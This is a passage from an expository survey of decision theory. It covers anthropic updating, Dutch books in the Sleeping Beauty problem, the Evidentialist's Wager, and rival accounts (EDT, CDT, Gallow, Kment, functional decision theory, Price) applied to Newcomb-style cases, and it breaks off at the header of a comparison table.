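| Rule | What makes a world more probable | Credence in X after "true" | Beauty's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
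| Self-indication | The number of observers in it with this evidence | 99% | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling, wide class | The share of its observers with this evidence | 99% | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling, minimal class | Whether it has any observer with this evidence | 50% | 1/2 |

The figures are for a case in which the copies and Beauty's wakings are the only observers. The wide version of self-sampling also raises the credence in X to 99%, so Christiano's double counting doesn't depend on being a thirder. With the minimal class, an agent updates only by ruling out worlds in which nobody has their evidence, and in a very large universe that may rule out almost nothing.

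The self-indication assumption causes a further problem if people can change the number of observers. A commenter on Christiano's bet imagined someone who cares only about how much money a charity gets. This person can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. They can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of themselves in any state of mind. Suppose they plan to buy the ticket and, if it wins, make 1,000 copies with the same evidence they have now.

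Under this plan, 1,001 people have that evidence if the ticket wins, but only one does if it loses. The agent's credence in winning is therefore (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1), or 91%. EDT values the plan at $91 and the donation at $10, though the ticket brings the charity only $1 on average. A win gives the charity $100 however many copies there are, so EDT isn't counting the payoff more than once. The copies only make winning more likely given the agent's evidence. DiGiovanni calls this kind of choice "managing the anthropic news". He finds it counterintuitive, but no different in principle from the smoking lesion or the termite letter.

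### Matching credences to a decision theory

Many philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT thinks each bet is fair, but if she accepts them all, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 20).

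A halfer who follows EDT avoids the loss by refusing the second bet. When she wakes, she assumes that if the coin landed tails she makes the same choice on both days, so she values the second bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

A thirder who follows EDT has a different problem, which the philosopher R. A. Briggs demonstrated in 2010. DiGiovanni gives the bets in general form, and one set of figures that fits it is:

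| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each waking | −$19 | +$6 on Monday and +$6 on Tuesday |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone values the Sunday bet at $1.50. On waking, a thirder who follows EDT values the next bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she accepts it and is certain to lose $2 overall. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. A halfer who follows EDT would value the same bet at −$3.50, and a thirder who follows CDT would value it at about −$2.33.

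She can also choose badly without a bookie. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Beauty chooses between an option that pays 5 if the coin landed heads and one that pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. Always choosing the first earns an average of 2.5, and always choosing the second earns an average of 2. But a thirder who follows EDT values the options at 5/3 and 8/3, so she takes the second.

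Let P(W) be the probability of a world W before the experiment, N the number of wakings in it, and X the result of a single bet. A halfer who follows EDT accepts the bet if the sum of P(W) × N × X over the worlds is positive. For her, N comes from the assumption that she makes the same choice at every waking. A thirder who follows CDT uses the same sum, but for her N comes from giving more credence to worlds with more wakings:

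| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Doesn't count N | Counts N once |
| Thirder | Counts N once | Counts N twice |

Briggs proved that the two combinations that count N once are safe from Dutch books. This seemed to show that the right credence for Beauty depends on which decision theory is right. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) builds on this work to study players who forget their earlier moves. It uses two combinations of a belief rule and a decision theory. Under both, the best advance plan is always an equilibrium, meaning that a player who expects to follow the plan everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now.

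Other work has questioned the pairing. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes bets that guarantee a loss for thirders who follow CDT in a more general version of the problem. Together with Hitchcock's bets against halfers, these would make CDT exploitable whatever Beauty's credence. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, under modest assumptions, there is a decision problem in which no theory of self-locating belief makes CDT recommend the best advance plan. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers, denies that CDT suits the Sleeping Beauty problem.

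A causalist can answer all these arguments the way two-boxers explain why they are poorer. According to the blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, followers of CDT lose in such games because the game pairs them with other followers of CDT, so the loss doesn't show that any of them chose badly. A follower of CDT who declined the bet while their partner still accepted it would have expected to lose even more.

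### A sure loss for both halfers and thirders

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops that assumption. In his example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

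Before the experiment, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if one of the rooms is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that costs 24 and pays 33 if neither room is grey. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
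| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. That rules out "black, then grey", and she should have a credence of 1/3 in each of the other three sequences. Halfers and thirders agree on this because each of these sequences includes exactly one waking in a white room. If she follows CDT, she expects the new bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than it costs, so she declines it.

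A follower of EDT also considers what she does in black rooms. The two colours play the same role in the experiment, so accepting the bet in a white room is strong evidence that she accepts it in a black one. If neither room is grey (probability 2/3), she expects to accept it twice and gain 18. Otherwise she accepts it once and loses 24. The bet's expected value is therefore 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts it, and by the same reasoning she accepts it in a black room.

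She overrates the bet because she has already ruled out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which accepting it in a black room loses money. Conitzer calls this a selection bias. Followers of CDT avoid it because they ignore black rooms when choosing in a white one.

The argument applies to followers of EDT who update on the colour of the room and treat their choice in one colour as evidence of their choice in the other. It applies to both halfers and thirders, and even self-sampling with the minimal reference class gives the same credences. A follower of EDT who doesn't update at all is safe, because accepting the later bets in both colours has an expected value of −3 before the experiment. Conitzer's example therefore supports Christiano's remedy more than abandoning EDT.

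Beauty could also escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right. One can also stipulate that a brain examination has shown that colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions. The bets still work if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

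The example doesn't require memory loss either. Two people who think alike and share a bank account would lose money on the same bets if they woke in separate rooms, one white and one black. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss for a pair is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one person. He also concedes that the argument doesn't apply where the choice is evidence about a lesion or a prediction, so a restricted version of EDT might survive it.

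Giving up updating has a drawback, because the same problem arises for evidence from reasoning. Suppose that X is true only if two independent statements are both true, and the agent gives each a credence of 50%. There are two copies, and each tries to prove a different statement and succeeds if that statement is true. The agent proves theirs, so their credence in X rises from 25% to 50%. They can now take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1.50 if it is false.

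Both copies have found proofs and bet if X is true, but only the agent has done so if X is false. After finding a proof, an agent following EDT therefore values the bet at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = +$0.25. Before anyone has found a proof, the policy of betting after a proof is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25. An agent who avoids this loss by refusing to update would have to treat a proof much as Christiano treats the calculator's answer. It is hard to see how such an agent could learn any mathematics in the ordinary sense, or which credences they should start from.

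### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong avoids these difficulties by asking what Beauty should do without first asking what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong works out the highest price she would want to pay, using only the coin's 50% chance of tails, her preferences and the fact that she makes the same choice each time.

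If she wants the largest total and pays £x for each coupon, buying is worth 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy at any price below about 67p, as a thirder following CDT would. If she cares about the average per waking, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x, so her limit is 50p, the same as for a halfer following CDT. The answer for a selfish Beauty depends on what she counts as herself, and Armstrong gives one definition of selfishness that leads to 67p and another that leads to 50p.

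The average also depends on whom it includes. If Beauty cares about ten people besides her wakings, her limit rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of people grows. Armstrong compares this to the self-sampling assumption, under which enlarging the reference class can similarly change a person's credences.

These results support the view that EDT should give more weight to a world with more copies only if the agent cares about the total. They rely on the principle that Beauty can commit on Sunday to what she will do later. For agents who aren't exact copies, Armstrong proposes "anthropic decision theory", in which agents adopt any assumption about how their decisions are linked that would be true if they all adopted it. He says this theory resembles EDT more than CDT but has different foundations. It leaves open what Beauty should believe about the coin.

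### Updating anyway

DiGiovanni defends followers of EDT who update by the self-indication assumption, or by self-sampling with a wide reference class, and denies that their sure losses reveal a mistake. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to accept the first bet and refuse the later one, so she avoids the sure loss. If she can't, she has only the later bet to consider when she wakes, and her credences make it a good one. He sees no reason for her to choose as if it were Sunday, when the coin could still land either way.

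EDT follows the same pattern in the termite case, where it favours becoming someone who refuses to pay, but only before the letter arrives. The position is consistent, but a Beauty who can't commit herself knows on Sunday that she will lose $2 by choosing well twice. Many people will find that hard to accept in a theory of rational choice.

DiGiovanni's other main argument is that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on a theory of choice. If Beauty should be a halfer under EDT and a thirder under CDT, someone undecided between the theories would have to adjust their credence in heads to match their confidence in each theory. They would have to adjust it again if they became less altruistic. He knows of no other subject where it makes sense to form beliefs this way.

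He also gives a reason for updating that doesn't involve bets. The probability that I would make a certain observation in a given world is the probability that I would exist there, multiplied by the share of its observers who make that observation. If I was equally likely to exist in every world, the result is self-sampling with a wide reference class. If my probability of existing in a world was proportional to its number of observers, the result is the self-indication assumption. A critic can reject both by denying that I could have been any of those observers.

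Refusing to update can also lead to bad betting decisions. Christiano's remedy assumes that the agent cares about every copy equally. Suppose instead that the agent cares only about their own money, and that a bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $2 if it is false. If a 99% reliable calculator shows "true", accepting seems obviously right. But if the agent's credence stays at 50% and they don't add up the copies' results, the bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so they reject it whatever the calculator shows.

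DiGiovanni's own example involves ten people in separate cubicles and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, one person, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who sees their own red jacket, doesn't update on it and cares only about themselves will value the bet at +$2 and accept. But before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 for each person. Someone who updates on seeing their jacket will have a credence of 1/11 in heads and will decline.

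So whether a follower of EDT does better by updating depends on whose results the agent cares about. An agent who cares about all the copies equally, and whose choices match theirs exactly, does better by adding up their results without updating, while a selfish agent does better by updating. The calculator bet goes wrong when an agent combines the impartial agent's sum with the selfish agent's credence.

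### The Evidentialist's Wager

Most decision theorists prefer CDT, but few can be certain of it. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that altruists who think CDT is probably right should usually still act as EDT recommends. The argument has three premises:

1. Since experts disagree, one should have at least some credence in EDT.
2. In a large universe, correlated copies make far more depend on the choice under EDT, but not under CDT.
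3. When one is unsure which theory is right, one should hedge, giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake.

Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise. Under EDT, taking only Box B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves exactly one more life than taking only Box B.

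Suppose the agent has a credence of only 1% in EDT. Without copies, one-boxing has a weight of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, and two-boxing has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. One-boxing wins if correlated agents multiply the stakes under EDT by more than 11.25, so twelve people choosing exactly alike would be enough. If the agent's choice made each of the others only 1 percentage point likelier to take one box, about 1,025 others would be needed. MacAskill and colleagues consider this requirement conservative, given one estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

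A causalist may doubt the third premise. MacAskill and colleagues support it with a case in which Box A is certainly empty and Box B may hold a million dollars. CDT is then indifferent between taking one box and taking both, so even someone 90% confident in CDT has nothing to lose by taking one. They also find that people are more likely to take one box when the stakes under EDT are higher. But hedging seems to lead to a regress, because an agent needs a further theory of how to choose under uncertainty about the two theories, and may be uncertain about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues admit this is a serious difficulty and claim only that if people should hedge, they should usually follow EDT.

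Hedging also requires a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues assign outcomes the same values under both, because EDT and CDT disagree only about probabilities. They deny that this biases the comparison toward EDT, since copies can also lower the stakes under EDT. For example, an agent may have an evil twin who makes the same choice about a smaller sum and spends the winnings on undoing the agent's good work.

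There might also be people who tend to take two boxes when the agent takes one. If they outnumbered the agent's copies, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people who reason alike usually choose alike, and that an exact balance between the two groups would be a remarkable coincidence. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how strong the correlation is. An agent who already knows a lot about how people like them choose may learn very little about the others from one more choice.

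The dispute over updating also affects the wager. Suppose the agent is 99% confident of having no copies and 1% confident of being one of 1,000 people who choose exactly alike. The expected number of people choosing is then 10.99, just short of the 11.25 needed. Under the self-indication assumption, the larger universe becomes much more probable and the expected number rises to 910. Followers of EDT who think the evidence is counted twice in Christiano's calculator bet should be suspicious of the 910 figure.

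If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many copies, and they save infinitely many lives whichever option they choose. To rank one-boxing higher even so, MacAskill and colleagues compare the expected results within larger and larger regions around the agent. If one act does better in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better act. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour one-boxing. A causalist might well see that as a reason not to hedge, since a theory they consider almost certainly false would determine the choice in nearly every case.

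The method also has an odd consequence, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge: moving the same people to different places, without making anyone better or worse off, can reverse which act it ranks higher. A view that avoids this will probably have to treat many infinite worlds as impossible to compare, and the wager may then provide no guidance about them.

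## Which evidence from a choice should count

The termite letter and the red light suggest that evidential decision theory (EDT) counts some evidence it should ignore. Other cases suggest that causal decision theory (CDT) leaves out too much. Several philosophers have concluded that the right theory counts some of the evidence a choice provides, but they disagree about which evidence that is.

### Betting on the Past

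Ahmed's best-known example is about a woman called Suzie. In the version that Ahmed gives in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, she must take one of two bets on a proposition, P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now. Suzie is a "soft determinist", which means she believes both that she is free to take either bet and that at every past time a cause already determined which one she would take.

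P seems to be about yesterday, which Suzie can't affect. If her credence in P is c, CDT values Bet 1 at 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1 and Bet 2 at c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever c is, so CDT recommends it. But if determinism is true, taking Bet 1 means the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. Taking Bet 2 means the past did cause her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1, and recommends Bet 2.

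The argument for Bet 1 has the same form as the argument for two-boxing, but it is harder to accept because nobody who takes Bet 1 can win the $10. In Newcomb's problem, a few two-boxers do find the million when the predictor is only 95% accurate. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one isn't taking that very bet.

Causalists have questioned the example's wording. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suggests that P may mean little more than that Suzie will take Bet 2 and not by chance. She could then make P false by taking Bet 1, so CDT would recommend Bet 2. CDT would also recommend Bet 2 if the bookmaker decided whom to pay by watching which bet she took, because the payment would then depend on her act.

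A version that mentions the laws of "the actual world" creates another confusion, which Schwarz illustrates with a bet that everything is just as it actually is. The bet can't lose. But someone about to take it could reason that if she bet against it instead, at least one thing would differ from how it actually is, so she would win. CDT would then seem to recommend betting against a logical truth. According to Schwarz, the sentence she bets on can express either a triviality or a complete description of this world, and the reasoning switches from one to the other.

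To avoid these problems, P would have to be a long list of physical states, each of which would lead to Bet 2 under the laws Suzie accepts. Schwarz thinks this version is much like Newcomb's problem, with P as a prediction that she will take Bet 2. It would be good news if P were true, but she can't affect whether it is, and Bet 1 pays $9 more either way. Schwarz leans towards the causalist's answer, though he has no strong intuition about the case.

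This position is consistent for someone who would take both boxes even if the predictor were perfect. Anyone who would hesitate to do so will probably find it no more convincing in this case.

### Betting on the laws

Schwarz thinks a companion case of Ahmed's is a more serious challenge. An agent has strong evidence for L, a deterministic system of laws. She can affirm or deny L, and she only wants to say something true. It seems obvious that she should affirm it.

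Standard versions of CDT don't recommend this. They evaluate each act by asking what would happen if the agent did it and the past were unchanged. Suppose she would be right if she affirmed L. Then L and the actual past must lead to her affirming it. If she denied L after the same past, L would have to be false, so her denial would be true. Denying L would therefore be right whenever affirming it would be, so CDT never values denying L less than affirming it, however strong the evidence for L.

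Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) uses a similar case as part of a dilemma for a wide range of decision theories. According to Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism*, the difficulty arises because CDT holds fixed whatever the agent can't influence. The agent can't influence the past or the laws, but under determinism the two together settle what she does, so one can't hold both fixed and suppose that she does something else.

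The philosopher Cian Dorr would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On his view, if Suzie had chosen differently, the past would have been slightly different all along. A version of CDT that uses such conditionals recommends Bet 2 and affirming L. Schwarz objects that Suzie still does nothing to bring P about, so it is hard to see why a causalist would take Bet 2. Kment adds that one can rewrite the bet to be about the laws, by making P the proposition that the laws lead from yesterday's actual state to Bet 2. Dorr's version of CDT then recommends Bet 1 again.

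Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, propose tying certain conditionals to facts about the actual world so that causalists can bet sensibly on the laws. In Betting on the Past, they would have Suzie ignore, for each act, any outcome she is certain would break the laws. That removes the chance of winning Bet 1 and the chance of losing Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

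Kment tests Williamson and Sandgren's approach by adding a coin tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws lead the agent to take Bet B. Bet A pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Bet B pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If the agent takes A, P is false, so A has only a 40% chance of winning, the chance of heads. If the agent takes B, P is true, so B has a 60% chance of winning, the chance of tails. But the laws allow either bet to win or lose, so the agent has no outcomes to ignore, and Williamson and Sandgren's proposals recommend A.

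James Joyce has a different reply. If the past and the laws settle what an agent does, he thinks, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should deliberate as if they don't. Kment's counterexample is an agent who is nearly certain of determinism and must choose between two bets:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

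By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should consider only the right-hand column and bet on indeterminism. She would then almost certainly lose a million dollars for a small chance of winning one. Betting this way seems much worse than taking Bet 1.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT by treating the laws as predictors. The defence relies on the fact that an agent's CDT values can change as she becomes more confident that she will choose one act. Schwarz now prefers to say that there is no fact about what an agent should do in either of Ahmed's cases. That avoids the bad advice, but only by giving no advice to someone with excellent evidence for L, who surely should affirm it.

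### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a challenge to CDT that doesn't depend on determinism. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Suppose his utilities are:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul isn't a psychopath |
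|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 conditional on pressing and 0.05 conditional on refraining. Under EDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85 and that of refraining is 0, so EDT recommends refraining.

Pressing the button wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, so CDT uses his current credence that he is one for both acts. If he is almost sure that he will refrain, that credence is about 0.05, and pressing is worth about 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5. CDT therefore recommends pressing. Egan thought this was clearly wrong, because pressing would give Paul strong evidence that he is about to kill himself.

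In reply, some causalists point out that Paul will become more confident of being a psychopath as he starts to favour pressing. Arntzenius and Joyce developed versions of CDT in which he should keep deliberating until the values of pressing and refraining stop changing. With these figures, the two values are equal once Paul is about 5.6% confident of pressing, because his credence in being a psychopath is then 10%. CDT then favours neither act, so he may press with a probability of 5.6%, or perhaps pick either one.

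Gallow finds this sort of instability disturbing because the agent can foresee it. Before he decides, Paul knows that pressing would be evidence that he is a psychopath. If he can predict that he will have this evidence once he chooses, he can take it into account beforehand.

### Gallow's rule: count news about improvement

Gallow has a formula for his view that evidence about the world should count in favour of an act only if it shows that the act would improve things. In a choice between two acts, A and B, the expected improvement from A is:

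Σ P(K | A) × [V(A & K) − V(B & K)]

The weights are the same as in EDT, but they apply to the difference in value between the two acts instead of to the value of one. Anything good that the agent would have either way cancels out. The agent calculates how much better A is than B using the credences they would have after choosing A, then how much better B is than A using the credences they would have after choosing B, and chooses the act with the higher figure.

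Taking both boxes always improves on taking one by £1,000, and smoking always improves on abstaining by 1, so Gallow recommends two-boxing and smoking, even to someone who can't introspect. By the same reasoning, John should keep his dollar when he sees the red light.

The rule departs from CDT in Paul's case. Given that he presses, he expects pressing to be worse than refraining by 85, and given that he refrains, he expects refraining to be worse by 5. Either way, he will think the other act would have been better, but he should refrain because the shortfall from refraining is much smaller.

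Gallow also has an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about danger. An agent knows that her fairy godmother predicted whether she would go to Aleppo or Damascus and left a cake in the predicted city. The prediction is 90% reliable if the agent goes to Damascus and 60% reliable if she goes to Aleppo. If she initially thinks she is equally likely to go to either city, CDT recommends Damascus. Now suppose there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and she initially thinks she is equally likely to take any of the six. She is then 83% confident of going to Aleppo, and CDT recommends Aleppo. Gallow's rule recommends Damascus however many roads there are, which seems right, since the extra roads make no difference to anything she cares about.

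With three or more acts, these comparisons can form a circle. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent has a reason of strength 115 to prefer the first box to the second, one of strength 80 to prefer the second to the third, and one of strength 15 to prefer the third to the first. Gallow adapts a method from voting theory, in which the agent acts on the strongest reasons and drops any that would complete a circle.

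This method can recommend an act that another act dominates. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent won't point to. She is always right about people who point with their left hand, but only half the time about people who point with their right, and pointing with the right hand costs $1. The agent will win nothing with the left hand and an average of $49 with the right, so the method recommends the right. Yet whichever box the agent points to with the right hand, pointing to it with the left would have earned $1 more.

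Gallow recommends the right hand, and most people would probably agree. But this violates the principle that one should never choose a dominated act, which is also the best-known argument for two-boxing. He answers that dominance always provides a reason, but that stronger reasons occasionally override it. Newcomb's problem has only two acts and no competing reason, so he can still recommend two-boxing. This is coherent, but a follower of EDT may ask why much better expected results justify choosing the right hand but not one-boxing, when both acts are dominated.

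Gallow's rule also doesn't help with Betting on the Past. If P is a background state, Bet 1 does $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so the rule recommends Bet 1, even though it can't win.

### Kment's rule: ask whether the facts allow the act

Kment's theory starts from Ahmed's cases. A fact is "unaffected" if the decision doesn't cause it. If nothing causes its own past, the unaffected facts include the laws and everything that has already happened. Kment thinks an agent should hold all of them fixed. Under standard versions of CDT, when the unaffected facts rule out an act, the agent evaluates it by imagining that those facts are slightly different. Kment considers this wishful thinking. He thinks the agent should instead evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

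Suppose Suzie is certain that the unaffected facts settle what she does. They then allow Bet 2 only if she in fact takes it, so assuming that they allow it is the same as conditioning on taking it. That is EDT's method, and she should take Bet 2. An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts leave every act open learns nothing from the assumption, and should follow CDT. For everyone else, the value of an act A is an average:

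w × (EDT value of A, if the facts settle the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A, if they don't)

The weight w is the agent's credence that the facts settle the choice, given that they allow A.

In Kment's version of Newcomb's problem, there is an even chance that the million is there. An agent who is certain that the facts settle the choice should use the EDT values, which are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. An agent who is certain that they don't should use the CDT values, which are 500,000 and 501,000.

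Now suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the facts settle the choice, and thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely in either case. Facts that settle the choice allow a given act only half the time, while facts that leave it open always allow it, so w is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. One-boxing is then worth about 663,000 and two-boxing about 338,000. One-boxing comes out ahead if the agent's credence that the facts settle the choice is above about 0.2%. Kment offers the theory as a compromise, but it implies that almost anyone who isn't sure that determinism is false should take one box.

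The smoking lesion is more awkward for Kment. On Schwarz's figures, the values of smoking and abstaining are −7 and −2 under EDT, and −4 and −5 under CDT. With the same even prior, the rule recommends abstaining if the agent's credence that the facts settle the choice is above two sevenths, or about 29%. The tickle defence avoids this result for an agent who already feels the desire to smoke, but then Kment's theory needs that defence as much as EDT does. Under the rule, an agent who is certain of determinism should also pay for the termite letter and for the red light, as EDT recommends, and it is hard to see why believing in determinism should make either payment sensible.

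Critics of such views usually object to a sudden jump in the values of the acts. An agent might believe that the past gave one of the acts a 99% chance of happening, then a 99.9% chance, then 99.99%. The values stay at 500,000 and 501,000 until the agent becomes certain that the past settled the matter, when they change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the relevant credences are conditional on the facts allowing the act, and that these credences change just as abruptly. That explains where the jump comes from, but the difference between a 99.99% chance and certainty still seems too small to matter so much.

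The theory can also go against an agent's evidence about the laws. In one of Kment's examples, an agent deciding whether to affirm L has these credences:

| Possibility | Credence | Allows affirming L? | Allows denying L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, and the past settles that she denies it | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| L is true, and the past settles that she affirms it | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| L is false, and her choice is open | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

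Given that the facts allow her to affirm L, the probability that she would be right is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Given that they allow her to deny it, the probability that she would be right is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. So she should deny L, even though she is 70% confident it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But Ahmed's original objection to CDT was that it implies people should deny laws they have good reason to believe.

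### Functional decision theory: count what depends on the procedure

Followers of functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treat their choice as the output of a decision procedure, something like a mathematical function. They ask which output would have the best results, counting every result that depends on it, including what other people or machines do if they run the same procedure or predict its output. They hold everything else fixed, as in CDT.

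In Newcomb's problem, what the agent should do depends on how the demon made her prediction. If the demon worked out what the agent's procedure would return, her prediction depends on the procedure's output, and the agent should take one box. The agent should take both if the demon used only facts that the output doesn't affect, such as the agent's height and birthplace. An agent who isn't sure which method the demon used can weight the two cases by their probabilities. With a 95% accurate demon, taking one box gives up the £1,000 in the second box in either case, but adds £900,000 to the expected contents of the first if the prediction depends on the output. The agent should therefore take one box if the probability that the demon modelled the procedure is above one in 900.

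Under functional decision theory, the agent in the smoking case should smoke, with or without a felt desire, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the agent's procedure returns. The homeowner should refuse to pay because the termites don't depend on the homeowner's procedure either. Paul's character presumably existed before his procedure returned anything. If so, functional decision theory is no better than CDT at keeping him from pressing the button.

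Betting on the Past is less clear. If P is a claim about what the past would lead Suzie to do, its truth depends on what her procedure returns, so she should take Bet 2. If P is a list of physical states, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say whether yesterday's particles would have been arranged differently had her procedure returned something else.

This is an instance of the main objection to the theory. A mathematical function's outputs are fixed, so supposing that it returned something else is like supposing that 7 + 5 were 13. Nobody has a settled account of what would follow from such a supposition, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The theory also needs a test for when two processes run the same procedure. Two exact copies clearly do, but a demon's rough model of someone may reach the same answer by different steps.

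Schwarz has also objected to what functional decision theory recommends when the dependence is clear. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same decision and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children, even though he already exists and remaining childless wouldn't change that.

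### Price's proposal: let the evidence settle what is causal

The other proposals discard some of the evidence an act provides. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, suggests keeping it and revising the notion of causation instead. He models this on Lewis's view that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should normally have a matching credence in it, such as a 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis made an exception for direct evidence of the result, such as a trustworthy crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads.

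Price thinks this exception is in tension with Lewis's two-boxing. Lewis lets the crystal ball override what people know about chances, but doesn't let a reliable predictor override what they know about causes. Price considers Newcomb's problem a crystal-ball case too, one in which the information depends on the act. If the agent takes only one box, that box will probably contain the million.

The philosopher Ned Hall proposed removing Lewis's exception. On his view, if a crystal ball is reliable, we should conclude that the coin's chance of landing heads was never 50%. Price extends this to causation. If an agent has taken everything else into account and their choice is still good evidence about what is in the box, they should conclude that the contents depend causally on the choice, in a strange way. On Price's view, beliefs about causes are beliefs about what to expect from acting, so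 they must match the conditional credences that EDT uses. CDT and EDT are then the objective and subjective faces of "the same practical coin" and can't give conflicting advice.

Price recommends taking one box in "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, such as his own, in which Satan makes the prediction and fills the box. In more realistic versions, he sides with the causalists and argues that followers of EDT should too, so someone with the smoking lesion should smoke. If he is right about causation, Suzie should presumably take Bet 2, since P is true if she takes it and false if she doesn't.

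Price expects both sides to call this a "verbal trick". A two-boxer can let Price use the word "cause" his way and still insist that Satan filled the box yesterday and that the second box holds another $1,000. Price's best answer is that his account explains why people should care about causes when they choose. If causation is instead a relation in the world with no necessary connection to what to expect from acting, causalists have to explain why it should guide choice.

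That is a fair demand, but causalists may think they can meet it by saying that they care about what their acts bring about. They can also deny that crystal balls pose a special problem for their view. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that such cases raise no new problems for CDT. In his view, some of the alleged problems aren't problems, some are about how to suppose that things had gone differently, and the rest are old problems in a new form.

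### The verdicts compared

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on how one fills in the case, and the last column gives the assumptions behind it.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Betting on the Past | Psychopath button | Assumptions behind the marked verdicts |
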